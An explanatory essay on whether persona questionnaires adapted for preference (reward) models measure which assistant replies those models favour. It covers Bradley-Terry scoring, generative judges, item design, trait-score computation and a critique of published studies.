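# Do agree/disagree persona questionnaires measure what a preference model favours?

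## Preference models and persona questionnaires

A preference model is a neural network that scores replies to prompts. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores as the reward when they train a language model to act as an assistant. Many papers call it a "reward model". Because the scores affect what an assistant learns to write, some researchers now study preference models in their own right. One simple method is to adapt a personality questionnaire. The tester takes a statement such as "I enjoy meeting new people", compares the model's scores for an agreeing and a disagreeing answer, and interprets the difference as a trait. It is unclear whether that difference shows which replies the model favours in ordinary use.

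### From comparisons to a score

In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Nathan Lambert describes the usual order of work. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations so that it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The preference model learns to predict those picks, and its scores guide the next stage of training.

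Annotators often record more than which reply they prefer. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, describes the eight-point scale used for early Claude models, which ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other and did not allow ties. Other interfaces allow ties, or ask only for a thumbs up or down. Nearly every developer then reduces each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply before training, which discards most of the extra detail.

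The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward scores of replies A and B to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Reply A mentions the scattering of short wavelengths and scores 2.0; reply B is vague and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual pick. Had the annotator chosen A, the penalty would be about 0.20. Had the annotator chosen B, it would be about 1.70, and the update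 would push the two scores closer together.

Two features of the formula matter for anyone who wants to read traits out of these scores. Only differences count: scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 0.82, so a score of 2.0 does not amount to approval of anything. And since each training comparison involves two replies to one prompt, nothing in the loss fixes how scores for one prompt line up with scores for another. The gap between two answers to one statement has a meaning under the formula, while the raw scores of answers to two different statements need some further assumption before anyone compares them. The size of a gap also needs care. Once developers have thrown away the annotators' stated strength of preference, a large gap stands for a choice that the model predicts with confidence, which may still be a choice that annotators cared little about. (Meta's Llama 2 team put the strength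 back into the loss as a margin, Lambert notes, and the Llama 3 team took it out again after seeing diminishing gains.)

Developers usually build a preference model by adding one small layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the reply into a single number. They typically train for only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

During reinforcement learning the policy, meaning the language model in training, writes replies to a stock of prompts. The preference model scores each whole reply, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ maximises

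$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, and the second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{ref}$. The penalty means that even a perfectly trained policy is a compromise between what scores well and what the starting model would have written anyway. Developers can also use the scores without any reinforcement learning, either by fine-tuning on the best replies out of many or by simply showing the user the best of N.

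According to Lambert, a preference model's single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface they use. He adds that human preferences drift over time and shift with framing, which violates the axioms that would justify one fixed scale. The same factors affect a score gap on a personality item.

### Scalar models and generative judges

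The design above is called a scalar, or discriminative, model. The other main design is a generative judge, a language model that writes its assessment as text. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, describes both as mainstream. A generative judge typically receives an instruction, the prompt and two replies, and it may write only a verdict or reason at length before giving one.

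*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open assistant, describes a judge that reasons before it scores. The judge sets out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first reply is far superior) to 6 (the second is). If the helpfulness scores tie, the ranking is used to separate them, so two replies with 4 points each and a ranking of 3 end up at 4.5 and 3.5. Comparing every pair among 16 replies would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranges the replies in a ring, compares each with its neighbours and averages the results. The reward for a reply can therefore depend on which replies are next to it, which cannot happen with a scalar model. NVIDIA also adds bonuses for brevity, so the policy's reward does not depend only on the judge's scores.

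Evidence on how common each design is remains indirect, because industrial training is mostly closed. The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still calls the Bradley-Terry model the most common kind, and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes scalar models as still popular while generative ones advance. Newer research leans toward generative models. Of the seven "top-tier" models that *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses for comparison, one is scalar and six are generative, although a paper that proposes a generative model has reason to pick generative rivals. I think developers' practice is a better guide than a list of baselines, and it does show a shift toward generative models. NVIDIA used a generative judge again for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped scalar models from post-training. For tasks without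 a checkable answer, DeepSeek uses the policy network as the judge, guided by written rubrics, and trains its generating and judging abilities together.

Sources disagree about whether generative judges are better than trained reward models, and much of the disagreement depends on whether the judge has been trained for the task. NVIDIA cites work in which generative judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and leave less room for reward hacking, where a policy finds replies that score well without being good. Lambert reports that generative judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on the benchmarks, but he means ordinary language models given a judging prompt. A table in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) fits his account: a scalar model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 0.693 overall, while the Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size scores 0.490 as a judge.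 Training closes much of that gap. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with their reference labels from 60.0% to 83.2%.

The paper's main result is that a judge's performance on a fixed test set may not predict how well it trains a policy. Judges that reasoned before the verdict agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only the verdict, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet when both kinds were used to train policies to write stories, the verdict-only judges produced higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. This evidence is limited because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods, the reference was itself a verdict-only model, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, a questionnaire is a fixed test set,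 so the same caution may also apply to it.

### One statement, two kinds of model

Suppose a tester wants to measure extraversion with the statement "I enjoy being the centre of attention". The tester asks a policy whether the assistant agrees, and the policy writes an answer, which might be "Disagree", a paragraph on why the statement doesn't apply to software, or a refusal. The tester can count the answers over many samples, or look up the probability that the policy assigns to each permitted word.

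A scalar preference model does not generate text, so the tester supplies both answers and runs the model twice, once on the statement followed by "Agree" and once on the statement followed by "Disagree". If the scores are 1.1 and 1.9, the gap is −0.8, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.31 that an annotator would pick the agreeing answer. The scores are grades for two replies an assistant might give, not self-descriptions by the model, and the tester needs to decide beforehand what they mean. A generative judge would receive both answers at once and might return nothing more precise than two whole numbers and a ranking.

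*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) applied this method to opinion surveys. Yang paired each question with each of its answer choices, scored the pairs with seven open preference models, and used the softmax function to convert the scores into a distribution over the choices. With two choices, this function is the Bradley-Terry formula. The method is appealing partly because it avoids the refusals, invalid answers and sensitivity to prompt format that affect surveys of policies.

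A preference model's scores can differ sharply from a language model's next-token probabilities. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten preference models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model put "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top. When the researchers looked at the most probable next tokens from fine-tuned language models, they tended to get common words such as "The" and "A". They allow that other prompts might have narrowed the difference, but a language model's probabilities are still a poor stand-in for a preference model's scores, because a likely first word of a sentence can be a bad answer.

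In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced large sets of persona statements written by a language model. Related work uses questions written for people, such as the OpinionQA set, which Santurkar and colleagues drew from Pew Research surveys in 2023. Yang's study applied those questions to preference models.

### Which preference models outsiders can examine

Questionnaire studies need access to a preference model's scores, and most of the accessible models come from small teams. Christian and colleagues took ten models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models. The ten have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all are built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Their developers include the company Skywork and several individual accounts.

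In December 2025 NVIDIA listed the 235-billion-parameter judge it had used for RLHF among the published checkpoints in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, so Christian and colleagues' 2025 statement that no major industrial or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model no longer holds. Outsiders can also obtain much of the human preference data behind the judge, which is rare; Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of open human preference data with a documented method. Outsiders learn nothing from the release about the models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train with. Having a copy of the final DeepSeek-V4 model would not give them DeepSeek's judge either, because the judge is a specialist policy in the middle of training, and the final model is a student distilled from more than ten specialists.

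Which models are open matters because their answers differ. Yang measured how closely each model's scores matched the overall views of respondents in PRISM, a dataset of conversations and feedback from people in many demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. They were more consistent in how they ordered demographic groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on OpinionQA. A tester might therefore apply a ranking from one model to another with some caution, but the level of agreement measured on an open model is weak evidence about the level for a closed one.

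### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists judge questionnaires by their reliability and construct validity, and both criteria apply here. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when nothing relevant has changed. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property that the tester claims to measure. A spelling test can give each pupil the same mark every week and still be a bad measure of intelligence, and re-marking it would not reveal the problem.

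A scalar preference model gives the same text the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences, so running the questionnaire twice doesn't provide a useful test of reliability. Rewording the questionnaire without changing its meaning does. Generative judges can be less consistent, since their written reasoning can vary between runs and their verdicts can depend on which reply comes first. To account for order effects, NVIDIA has its judge assess each reply in both positions, and Raychev and colleagues dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out when the order changed.

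Validity is harder to establish. Yang notes that some preference models exceed 95% on RewardBench, but picking the better of two replies is a different task from expressing a personality, so high accuracy on the benchmark does not establish validity. A model with strong acquiescence scores "Agree" above "Disagree" whatever the statement. If it were given twenty statements that all describe an extravert, it would come out as extraverted every time, under any wording, but it would also favour agreeing with "I prefer to spend my evenings alone".

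## Deciding what a trait score is meant to show

Acquiescence would invalidate the claim that such a model favours extraverted assistants, but not the narrower claim that it scores "Agree" above "Disagree" on those twenty statements. A tester therefore needs to decide what the score is meant to show before choosing any items, and there are at least four options.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

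The smallest claim is that the preference model scores "Yes" above "No" after a single statement, such as "I enjoy meeting new people". Running a scalar model twice, once with each answer, is enough to check this. The result doesn't show which answer the model would favour for any other statement, or even for this one with "Agree" in place of "Yes".

The claim that the model favours assistants that say they are sociable is a bigger one. Supporting it takes many trait statements, some of them reversed, and answers worded in several ways, including full sentences like those an assistant would write. If the preference for sociable answers disappears when "Yes" becomes "I do, very much", the model was responding to the word "Yes" rather than to the trait.

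The next claim is that the model favours replies that display the trait. Suppose a user wants help with a birthday invitation. One reply is chatty and asks about the guests, while the other is just as useful but reserved. To test the claim, the tester needs score gaps on many such pairs, with length and quality held equal. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 paper on how assistants refuse requests, used this kind of design to compare five preference models' scores for five refusal strategies. The comparison was between ways of handling a request and didn't involve the assistant's description of its own character.

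Evidence about professed traits can't replace evidence about displayed ones. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) refers in its subtitle to a "dissociation" between self-reports and behaviour in language models, and preference models could show a similar split. A preference model might reward chatty replies but penalise an assistant that claims to enjoy company, because users find the chat pleasant and the claim false. A model that favours displays of a trait therefore doesn't necessarily favour claims to have it, although its preference for the displays is better evidence of what users will encounter.

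The most ambitious claim is that training on the scores will produce a policy with the trait. Here the tester needs an actual trained policy, a comparison with the model it started from, and preferably a control trained on different scores. The mathematics of the training objective shows why the gap alone is not enough. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the known solution, which in the notation used above is

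$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a score gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the sociable reply over the reserved one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the starting model writes both equally often, the sociable reply ends up with 88% of the total. If it writes one sociable reply for every thousand reserved ones, the ideal policy still writes only about seven. Real training may not reach this ideal.

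### The case for a disposition

The best defence of saying that a preference model "favours" sociable replies is that the word describes a disposition, which requires neither feeling nor intention. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, even if it never does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have long connected statements about dispositions, such as "salt is soluble", with conditionals, such as "salt would dissolve if someone put it in water".

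*Extended Intelligence* (2022) lists the philosopher McKitrick's rules of thumb for recognising a disposition. A disposition has a characteristic manifestation, specific circumstances trigger that manifestation, a conditional about what would happen is typically true of the object, and people can name the disposition with a phrase such as "the disposition to break when struck". A preference model can satisfy all four. The manifestation is a higher score, and the trigger is a prompt with two replies that differ in sociability. The conditional is that if a tester supplied two such replies, the more sociable one would score higher. The disposition can be named "a disposition to reward sociable replies". The conditional is unusually easy to check because a tester can run the same preference model on thousands of new pairs, whereas a glass breaks only once.

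The argument depends on the ranking being stable across contexts. Christian, Thompson and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that it is. They gave ten preference models 54 wordings of a question, half asking for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. Models built on Llama differed consistently from those built on Gemma in how they ranked words about achievement and words about relationships, and the difference reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. It would not have reversed if the models merely favoured certain words. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the differences were in the same direction under both questions, which looks more like a response to the words themselves. All 54 wordings also asked for a one-word answer, so they cover a narrow range of contexts.

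A single failure to show the preference wouldn't prove that the model lacks the disposition. Philosophers use the word "mask" for something that stops a disposition from showing. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison that is still disposed to kill even though its victim has taken the antidote. In a preference model, a preference for short replies could mask a preference for sociable ones, which tend to be longer. A tester could avoid ever giving up the claim by proposing a new mask after each failure, so it is safer to list the likely masks in advance and build pairs of replies without them.

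I think the case succeeds, but it establishes little about the model's mind. By the same standard, a preference model can have a disposition to reward long replies or common words, which nobody would call a character trait. Mental states do involve dispositions. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example of belief, which disposes a person to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. But these dispositions are richer than a tendency to give high scores. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

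A disposition to reward falls well short of a desire on Stalnaker's account, because there is no sign that a belief about the consequences affects the scoring. Even if high scores bring about sociable assistants once developers train on them, a scalar model gives a reply the same score whether developers use the number for training or discard it.

### Whose "I" is it?

There is a more basic problem with concluding from a questionnaire that a preference model "is introverted". The model grades replies in which "I" refers to the assistant, so a score gap is evidence about the kind of assistant the model rewards. Similarly, a shy call-centre recruiter may prefer applicants who say they love talking to strangers, and her choices are evidence about the kind of employee she wants.

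However, many preference models start from a language model that developers have already trained to write as an assistant, and some of that assistant's character might survive in the network and influence the scores. But even in a language model, it isn't obvious whose preferences a test measures. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks, first as the default assistant and then under prompts for other personas. The preferences of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's.

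The same researchers propose three tests for an internal representation of how favourably a model evaluates something: it should predict the model's choices, change when the model's preferences change, and alter the choices when researchers intervene on it. They found a direction in Gemma's activations that passed all three. Similar tests on a preference model could show whether it contains an evaluation of its own that goes beyond grading. A questionnaire measures only the output scores, so it can't show whether the model contains such an evaluation.

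### Three readings of one "No"

If a preference model scores "No" well above "Yes" after "I enjoy meeting new people", it may be penalising sociability. It may instead be rewarding accuracy, since an AI doesn't meet people in the ordinary sense, or modesty, since "Yes" sounds a little like self-praise.

Human preference data give some support to the accuracy reading. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human-like a text sounds by comparing the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, gives it after "he said" or "she said" with the probability after "it said". Across five preference datasets, the preferred replies sounded less human on average. For example, when the question was "how old are you?", a reply that began "I am an AI" was preferred to "i am 30 years old". An annotator in the paper's follow-up study disliked an AI implying that it was sorry, because AIs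 do not feel things.

But the same data also fit a dislike of sociability. Human-like tone correlated with social closeness (0.87) and warmth (0.45), and the preferred replies were colder and more distant as well as less human-like. The data support the modesty reading less, since the preferred replies also sounded higher in status. The overall differences were small, about 4% in PRISM, the dataset where they were largest. The direction reversed for greetings, though not by a statistically significant amount. Averages like these can make a reading plausible, but they can't show which reading explains a particular "No".

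Further items can. The table gives the answer that each reading predicts the model will score higher, and includes a simple bias toward "No".

| Statement | Penalises sociability | Rewards accuracy | Rewards modesty | Always favours "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I enjoy meeting new people" | No | No | No | No |
| "I find it tiring to meet new people" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "I talk too much at parties" | No | No | Yes | No |
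| "I can keep up a friendly conversation with a stranger" | No | Yes | No | No |

If a tester can add only one more item, the friendly conversation is the best choice. It describes something sociable that an AI can truthfully claim, so "Yes" should win only if the preference model is favouring accuracy. If "No" wins again, the party item helps to separate a dislike of sociability from a liking for modesty, because it describes something sociable but unflattering. The tiredness item then separates a dislike of sociability from a bias toward "No". Several of these influences may affect the same score, so the tester needs a handful of statements of each type and should look at the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

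Another option is to change the speaker. If the prompt asks for a reply in the voice of a retired teacher called Maria, "Yes" is no longer a false statement by an AI, so any effect of accuracy should shrink. An unchanged gap would be hard to interpret, because the persona may not affect the model's scores. Yang found that adding a demographic description to the prompt had little effect on preference models' answers.

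The tester can also add a third answer, such as "I'm an AI, so I don't meet people, but I'm happy to talk". If it scores higher than both "Yes" and "No", the forced choice was between two answers the model scores poorly. This is plausible because a 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found that non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well for both the best and the worst thing ever.

### "Human value judgments" and "perspectives"

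Researchers often use words that imply a claim their method only partly supports. Christian and colleagues attributed values to people when they wrote in 2025 that reward models "directly encode human value judgments". Yang instead attributes values to the models, writing of "reward model perspectives" and of the models' opinions, attitudes and values.

The 2025 study's method does suit the words "value judgments". Its prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, and an answer such as "love" makes no claim about the assistant, so the problem of the first-person "I" doesn't arise. The evidence for the word "human" is weaker. The researchers compared the models' rankings of thousands of people, things and concepts with votes on a public website. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29. Leaving ties aside, this means a model and the voters put about 65% of pairs in the same order,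 compared with 50% by chance. The researchers note that the voters were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not, so some of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself.

The word "directly" is harder to defend, because Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced part of the pattern in the scores to the base model. In their 2026 paper, they write more cautiously that reward models are *designed* to represent human preferences.

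Even a perfect copy of annotators' choices would reflect more than their values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety, then rated replies from 21 language models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures meant to capture the stated qualities. People who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it, so the stated priorities had some bearing on the ratings. Still, "annotators' choices, with traces of the base model" would describe the content of the scores better than "human value judgments".

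Yang's "perspectives" raises a different problem. In an opinion survey, 60% for an answer means six in ten respondents chose it as their own view. When Yang converts reward scores into shares, 60% means at best that annotators would prefer that answer from an assistant six times in ten. A person can hold an opinion and still not want an assistant to assert it. Cheng and colleagues suspect something like this in PRISM, where many prompts concern values and people showed the strongest preference for a less human-like tone.

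A perspective should also stay the same when someone asks the question differently. Yang's main experiments used one multiple-choice format, and Yang leaves wider tests of formatting, and tests of language models trained on the scores, to future work. The method supports the smallest of the four claims for many questions, 493 in OpinionQA alone, and gives some reason to expect a broader pattern in the opinions the models favour. Yang's subtitle, *Whose Opinions Do Reward Models Reward?*, describes that result more accurately than the word "perspectives" does.

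## Building the questionnaire and computing the score

Yang could use survey questions that Pew Research had already asked people, but a tester measuring a trait such as sociability usually has to write or adapt the items. It is safest to settle the trait, the wording, the permitted answers and the scoring rule before looking at any scores, because adjusting them afterwards can unintentionally bias the result.

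### Writing the items

"Sociability" could mean enjoying company, starting conversations or wanting many friends, and a preference model might treat these differently. The tester should therefore start by defining the trait in one sentence and drop any statement that falls outside that definition.

Items can be broad or narrow. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares two questionnaires with two risk-taking tasks. The BFI-44 is a standard inventory of 44 short self-descriptions that cover five broad traits and never mention risk. DOSPERT covers risky activities, and its gambling items resemble the tasks. Narrow items like these are more likely to predict similar behaviour, but a correct prediction is then weaker evidence of a general trait.

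Each trait statement also needs a reversed partner of similar length and tone, such as "I avoid meeting new people" for "I enjoy meeting new people". The tester has to score both "agree" and "disagree" for the reversed statement rather than flip the sign of the original gap. When Christian and colleagues asked preference models for the best and the worst thing ever, many words scored badly as answers to both questions. The scores also separated positive words more finely when the question asked for something good. A statement and its reverse may therefore produce gaps of different sizes even in a model that treats the trait consistently.

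The BFI-44 has 16 reversed items and 28 ordinary ones. If a model gives every agreeing answer the same bonus, the bonus raises the trait score on 28 items and lowers it on 16, so a plain average over all 44 would keep (28 − 16)/44, or 27%, of it. Equal numbers of each kind would cancel the bonus. DOSPERT has no reversed items, so the whole bonus would stay in the score.

### Fixing the prompt and choosing a format

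The tester then keeps everything around the statement the same: the instructions, any list of options, the point where the assistant's reply begins, and the capitalization. The smallest model in Christian and colleagues' study gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "Love" 4.28 as answers to the same question, a difference large enough to distort many score gaps. Presenting one item at a time and repeating the instructions prevents earlier items from influencing later ones.

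There are three common ways to turn a statement into something a preference model can score.

| Format | Prompt | Texts to score | What else can affect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Is this true of you? I enjoy meeting new people." | "Yes" and "No" | How the model scores the two words in general |
| Full sentence | "Do you like meeting new people?" | "Yes, I love getting to know someone" and "No, I prefer people I already know" | Length, tone and fluency |
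| Statement as text | One fixed request, or nothing | "Meeting new people is a pleasure" and "Meeting new people is a chore" | Whether each statement is true or well written |

Yes/no answers take little compute to score and are easy to match, but the words themselves also affect the score. Christian and colleagues found that all ten of their models gave higher scores to more common English words when the question asked for the best thing ever, partly because positive words are more common. After the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". If "Yes" and "No" differ in how common they are, that difference could affect every gap.

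Full sentences are closer to what an assistant would write, but it is hard to change a reply's stance without changing anything else. To deal with this, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, wrote each reply in 16 styles. They gave six models a description of a user and two replies, one with the user's values and the other in the user's preferred style. On average, the models chose the reply in the preferred style about 33 percentage points more often. A tester who uses full sentences should therefore write several versions of each answer and compare every agreeing version with every disagreeing one, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

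Scoring the statement itself avoids the words "yes" and "no", and an impersonal statement also avoids the question of who "I" is. The difference between two statements' scores has its usual meaning under the Bradley-Terry formula only if both statements are replies to the same request, such as "Tell me something about meeting people". If they are separate texts with no request before them, the model is grading unrelated inputs, which the formula doesn't cover.

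### From two scores to a gap

Suppose a scalar model scores "Yes" at 1.3 and "No" at 0.5 as replies to "I enjoy meeting new people". The score gap is 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer "Yes" is about 0.69.

The tester should score every permitted answer, including any neutral one. If "I'm an AI, but I'm happy to chat" scores 2.5, softmax gives it a probability of 70%, with 21% for "Yes" and 9% for "No". "Yes" is still 2.2 times as likely as "No", because adding a third answer doesn't change the gap between their scores.

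Questionnaires with a seven-point scale need one more step. The 2026 study of risk-taking leaves out the midpoint, 4. It adds up a language model's probabilities for 5, 6 and 7, does the same for 1, 2 and 3, and subtracts the logarithm of the second sum from the logarithm of the first. A tester can apply the same rule to a preference model after converting its seven scores to probabilities with softmax.

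Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. In the softmax calculation, an extra 10 points would multiply every term by $e^{10}$, which cancels out. The constant also cancels in the formula for the ideal trained policy, because it appears in both the numerator and $Z_x$.

Each prompt can have its own constant, so comparing raw scores across prompts can mislead. Suppose the same model scores "Yes" at −4.0 and "No" at −5.1 after "I like working in a team". The gap is 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the first statement, so the model favours agreement slightly more for the second. Comparing only the "Yes" scores would wrongly suggest that it favours agreement much more for the first.

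Multiplying the scores changes the probability. If a developer tripled them all, "Yes" and "No" would score 3.9 and 1.5, and the probability would rise from 0.69 to about 0.92. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains the scale because it penalises gaps that are too large or too small to match the annotators' choices. For a model trained with that loss, a gap of 0.8 is a prediction that annotators would choose "Yes" 69% of the time. The prediction may still be wrong for personality items, which look little like ordinary requests to an assistant. Checking it would require human comparisons of the same answers.

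The scale is arbitrary if developers trained the model with another kind of loss or rescaled its scores afterwards. The scale doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, because the highest-scoring reply stays highest after rescaling. In reinforcement learning, tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by three.

Open models score replies on very different scales. For the same question and the same set of words, the average scores of the ten models in Christian and colleagues' study ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and the variances from under 0.001 to 12.0. A gap of one standard deviation would mean a preference probability of 0.97 in the model with the widest spread and no more than 0.51 in the one with the narrowest. Two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, built on the same base, had variances of 12.0 and 1.0. To compare gaps across models, a tester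 can divide each gap by that model's standard deviation on a shared set of replies.

### Combining the items

Let $\bar g_F$ be the average gap on the ordinary items and $\bar g_R$ the average gap on the reversed ones. The trait score is

$$T = \frac{\bar g_F - \bar g_R}{2}$$

Any fixed bonus for agreement raises both averages equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose four ordinary items have gaps of 0.8, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.1, and four reversed items have gaps of 0.5, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The averages are 0.9 and 0.4, and the trait score is half the difference, 0.25. Using only the ordinary items would have given a score of 0.9. The agreeing answer scores higher on seven of the eight items, which also suggests that much of the 0.9 came from a preference for agreement.

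The uncertainty in a scalar model's trait score comes from the choice of items. With these eight items, the standard error is about 0.16 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.65. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no preference. Forty items with the same averages and spread would narrow the interval to about 0.10 to 0.40.

That calculation assumes that the items are independent. Five rewordings of one statement are closer to one item than to five, so the tester should treat them as a group. One way to do this is to bootstrap by group: draw whole groups at random with replacement, recalculate the trait score, and repeat thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Reporting the median gap also helps, because one extreme item can dominate an average.

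### Handling a generative judge

The instruction given to a generative judge is part of the questionnaire, because the judge might give different verdicts when asked for the "better", "more honest" or "more likeable" reply.

The tester should run the judge several times with each answer first. Suppose "Yes" wins nine of ten runs when it comes first and five of ten when it comes second. Its overall share is 14 out of 20, or 0.70, which gives log odds of 0.85. The tester can use this number as the equivalent of a scalar model's gap. The tester should also report the order effect, since the judge shows no preference when "Yes" comes second. The 20 runs reduce the noise in one item, but they still count as one item in the confidence interval.

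If "Yes" won all 20 runs, the odds would be infinite. A common fix is to add half a win to each side, which gives log odds of 3.7. Some judges rate each answer out of five instead. The tester can average the rating differences, but the formula for turning gaps into probabilities doesn't apply to those averages.

The judge also needs to reason before every verdict or before none. In Ghate and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy at applying a user's values rose by 5 to 6 points when it reasoned first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 didn't improve.

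### Yang's seven preference models

Yang tested seven models, all from 2023: Beaver, Starling, UltraRM, one from the LLM-Blender project and three from OpenAssistant. The largest has 13 billion parameters. Each text Yang scored contained the survey question, a numbered list of all the choices, and one of those choices as the answer.

The 493 OpinionQA questions come with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. PRISM's 27,172 conversations come from people in many countries, also divided into 60 groups. Yang measured the alignment between a model's shares $D_M$ and a group's shares $D_G$ as

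$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D(D_M(q), D_G(q))}{D^*}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D$ is a distance between two sets of shares, and $D^*$ is its largest possible value. For OpinionQA the distance takes account of the order of the choices, so "very good" is closer to "somewhat good" than to "very bad". For PRISM it doesn't.

Yang distinguishes absolute alignment, the value of $A$, from relative alignment, the order in which a model ranks the groups. Absolute alignment depended mostly on the choice of model, but some of that may be due to the scale of each model's scores. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree. A model with a gap of 0.8 gives 69% agreement, so its alignment is 0.91. Tripling its scores would lower its alignment to 0.68. A second model that slightly favours disagreement, with a gap of −0.1, would get 0.88, so it would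 score higher than the rescaled model even though it favours the minority answer.

Relative alignment was more consistent. The models tended to match the same groups best, especially people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average rank correlation between models was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. With only two groups to rank, a five-to-two split among the seven models gives an average of 0.05. Agreement was weaker on PRISM, where the correlations Yang lists for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

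This consistency doesn't necessarily mean that the models favour those groups' opinions. A model whose scores are close together spreads its shares almost evenly over the choices, so it will match any group whose members disagree. The models matched people with extreme political views poorly, which fits this explanation. A simple way to check is to calculate the alignment of a model that scores every answer equally. If the groups ranked in a similar order, the ranking would be weak evidence of which opinions the real models favour.

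Yang argues that relative results matter more because two preference models with the same rankings would train the same policy. That is true of best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Yang also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person, an instruction to answer as that person, or a question and answer about the person's background. Yang reports "almost no" statistically significant effects, although the overall tests found small but highly significant effects, between 0.064 and 0.148. Both can be true if steering shifted the scores slightly without making them match the target group. Most models ranked better without steering.

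Ghate and colleagues found a much stronger effect of context. Their best model picked the reply that suited the user 42% of the time with no information about the user and about 75% of the time with a full profile. The profile contained around 200 statements of the user's values, whereas Yang's descriptions gave a single fact, such as an age group, which is a poor guide to a person's opinions. Four of Ghate and colleagues' six models were also generative judges, which are built to follow instructions.

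Yang used a single question format and checked it on one question, about robots taking people's jobs. Varying the list, order and labels of the choices made no significant difference to how the models ranked the answers, but this doesn't show that the other 492 questions are equally stable. Yang also left out the option to refuse. On BBQ, a separate test of stereotypes that includes "unknown" as an answer, Beaver never scored "unknown" highest, while two of the OpenAssistant models tended to. Adding a refusal option could therefore change some models' survey results much more than others'.

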